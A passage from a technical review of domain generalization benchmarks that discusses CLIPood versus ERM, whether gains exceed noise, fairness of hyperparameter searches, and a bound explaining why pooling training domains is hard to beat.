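| Weight averaging | 73.6 | 53.0 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 57.1 |

CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state, beats ERM by 12.6 points, a far larger gap than any in DomainBed. But ERM is a poor baseline here, because fine-tuning with it made the network 6 points worse than the pretrained one. Simple weight averaging beats ERM by 8.1 points, while CORAL, which aligns the training domains, does slightly worse than ERM.

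Each method used the hyperparameters its creators recommended, and the methods were not given equal hyperparameter searches, so earlier tuning on these same datasets could explain part of the lead. Keeping one configuration chosen on a single dataset, as Lyou and colleagues did, would have limited this effect. Still, a gap this large probably reflects a real benefit from preserving what the network learned in pretraining.

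The choice of pretrained model can matter more than the choice of method. In MMDG-Bench, the largest CLIP model scored 91.1% on the actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures without any training on them. This was 20 points above the best specialised method that used video and sound. On the kitchen videos, however, the same CLIP model scored 33.0%, compared with 59.8% for ERM.

### Are the remaining differences noise?

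A difference can be "within the noise" because it is small or because the experiment is too crude to measure it. In DomainBed, the difference between CORAL and ERM is within the noise because it is small. Their averages differ by 0.2 points, and the standard error of that difference is also about 0.2 if errors on different datasets are independent. A true difference of more than 0.6 points on these seven datasets is therefore unlikely, although the standard error is only a rough estimate because it comes from three repetitions.

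Gupta and Sethi provide an example of the second. Their method scored 1.61 points below ERM, but with only four datasets their test could not establish a difference.

Gupta and Sethi's experiment also helps identify causes, because it includes a control that few comparisons have. They ran the method's training procedure with all its extra loss terms switched off and its feature scales fixed. This control scored 1.7 points below ERM on average, and switching on the method's own components changed the score by less than 0.1 points. Almost the whole deficit therefore came from incidental differences in the procedure. For instance, it passed data through the network six times per update where ERM did so once, which changed the running averages used to normalize the network's features. They also found that a programming error had kept one of the loss terms at zero throughout.

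Giving every method the same hyperparameter search and an honest selection rule does not remove such differences, which could just as easily have favoured the new method. A reported gain may be repeatable and involve no tuning on target data, and still have nothing to do with the idea the paper proposes.

Noise is a poor explanation for the largest gains. SWAD beat ERM in all 15 dataset comparisons in Yu and colleagues' three lists, and MOOSA's lead on motor faults was similar across four targets. The claim that honest selection leaves no gains beyond noise is reasonable for the methods in DomainBed but wrong in general.

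### Was the test fair to specialised methods?

DomainBed gives each method 20 random hyperparameter combinations, and one objection is that this favours ERM, which has fewer settings. *Moment Alignment* cut the number to five and called the comparison fair because the limit applied to every method. But the same number of trials doesn't give every method the same chance. Suppose a method works well only if each of its $k$ sensitive settings falls in the best quarter of its range. The probability that at least one of 20 random trials succeeds is

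$$1-\left(1-4^{-k}\right)^{20},$$

which is 99.7% for one sensitive setting, 72% for two and 27% for three. The oracle results can't settle the matter, since the oracle chooses from the same 20 candidates.

Other evidence suggests that the number of trials is not the main problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no significant improvement beyond 20 trials. Napoli and Borin searched a grid over the learning rate and each method's own settings, so methods with more settings got more trials than ERM. Their objectives still didn't beat it. In MMDG-Bench, specialised methods won with only 11 candidates each.

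The search ranges are a more serious concern, because the people who ran the benchmark, not the methods' designers, chose them. MMD shows how much a range can matter. In the original protocol, its accuracy on DomainNet was 23.4%, with a standard error of 9.5 points, while ERM scored 40.9%. That one result put MMD last. If it had matched ERM on DomainNet, its average would have been 69.3%, 0.3 points below ERM's.

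Yu and colleagues used the lower range in their new list for the ResNet-50, and MMD matched ERM on DomainNet and rose from tenth place to fifth. With the vision transformer, MMD came last again, 14 points behind ERM on VLCS, so the new range may not have suited that network. A very low score for a specialised method can therefore mean that the search failed. A developer could often notice this without target data, as Yu and colleagues did from the training loss.

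The datasets may also obscure what a method can do. If Salaudeen and colleagues are right that most popular benchmarks don't penalise a model for relying on spurious correlations, we can learn little from a tie with ERM on them about a method built to avoid such correlations. IRM clearly beat ERM only on Colored MNIST, and only with oracle selection.

Zhu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why pooling the training domains is hard to beat on the usual datasets. Suppose a classifier can also use some information $m$ about the domain, such as the age of the annotator who labelled a sentence. Let $f_0(x)$ be the best classifier that ignores this information and $f_1(x,m)$ the best one that uses it, with error rates $R_0$ and $R_1$. Let $\gamma(x,m)$ be the difference between the probabilities of the two likeliest labels, given $x$ and $m$. Then

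$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(x,m)\,\mathbf{1}[f_0\neq f_1]\big]\ \le\ R_0-R_1\ \le\ P(f_0\neq f_1).$$

Suppose two equally common groups of annotators disagree about 20% of sentences. The first group calls such a sentence offensive 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Averaged over both groups, the probability is 55%, so $f_0$ predicts "offensive" for everyone. The informed classifier instead predicts "not offensive" for the second group, which changes the prediction in 10% of all cases, with a margin of $0.8-0.2=0.6$. By the theorem, the benefit is between 6 and 10 points, and here it is exactly 6.

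On most of DomainBed's datasets, the same classifier can be best in every domain, so $f_0$ and $f_1$ agree and knowing the domain does not help. With enough varied data, ERM can approach that classifier on its own.

This explains ERM's strength on the usual benchmarks, but the methods that tied with it there have the same limit when the right answer depends on the domain. CORAL, IRM and the other methods in DomainBed also predict from the picture alone, so the theorem applies to them too.
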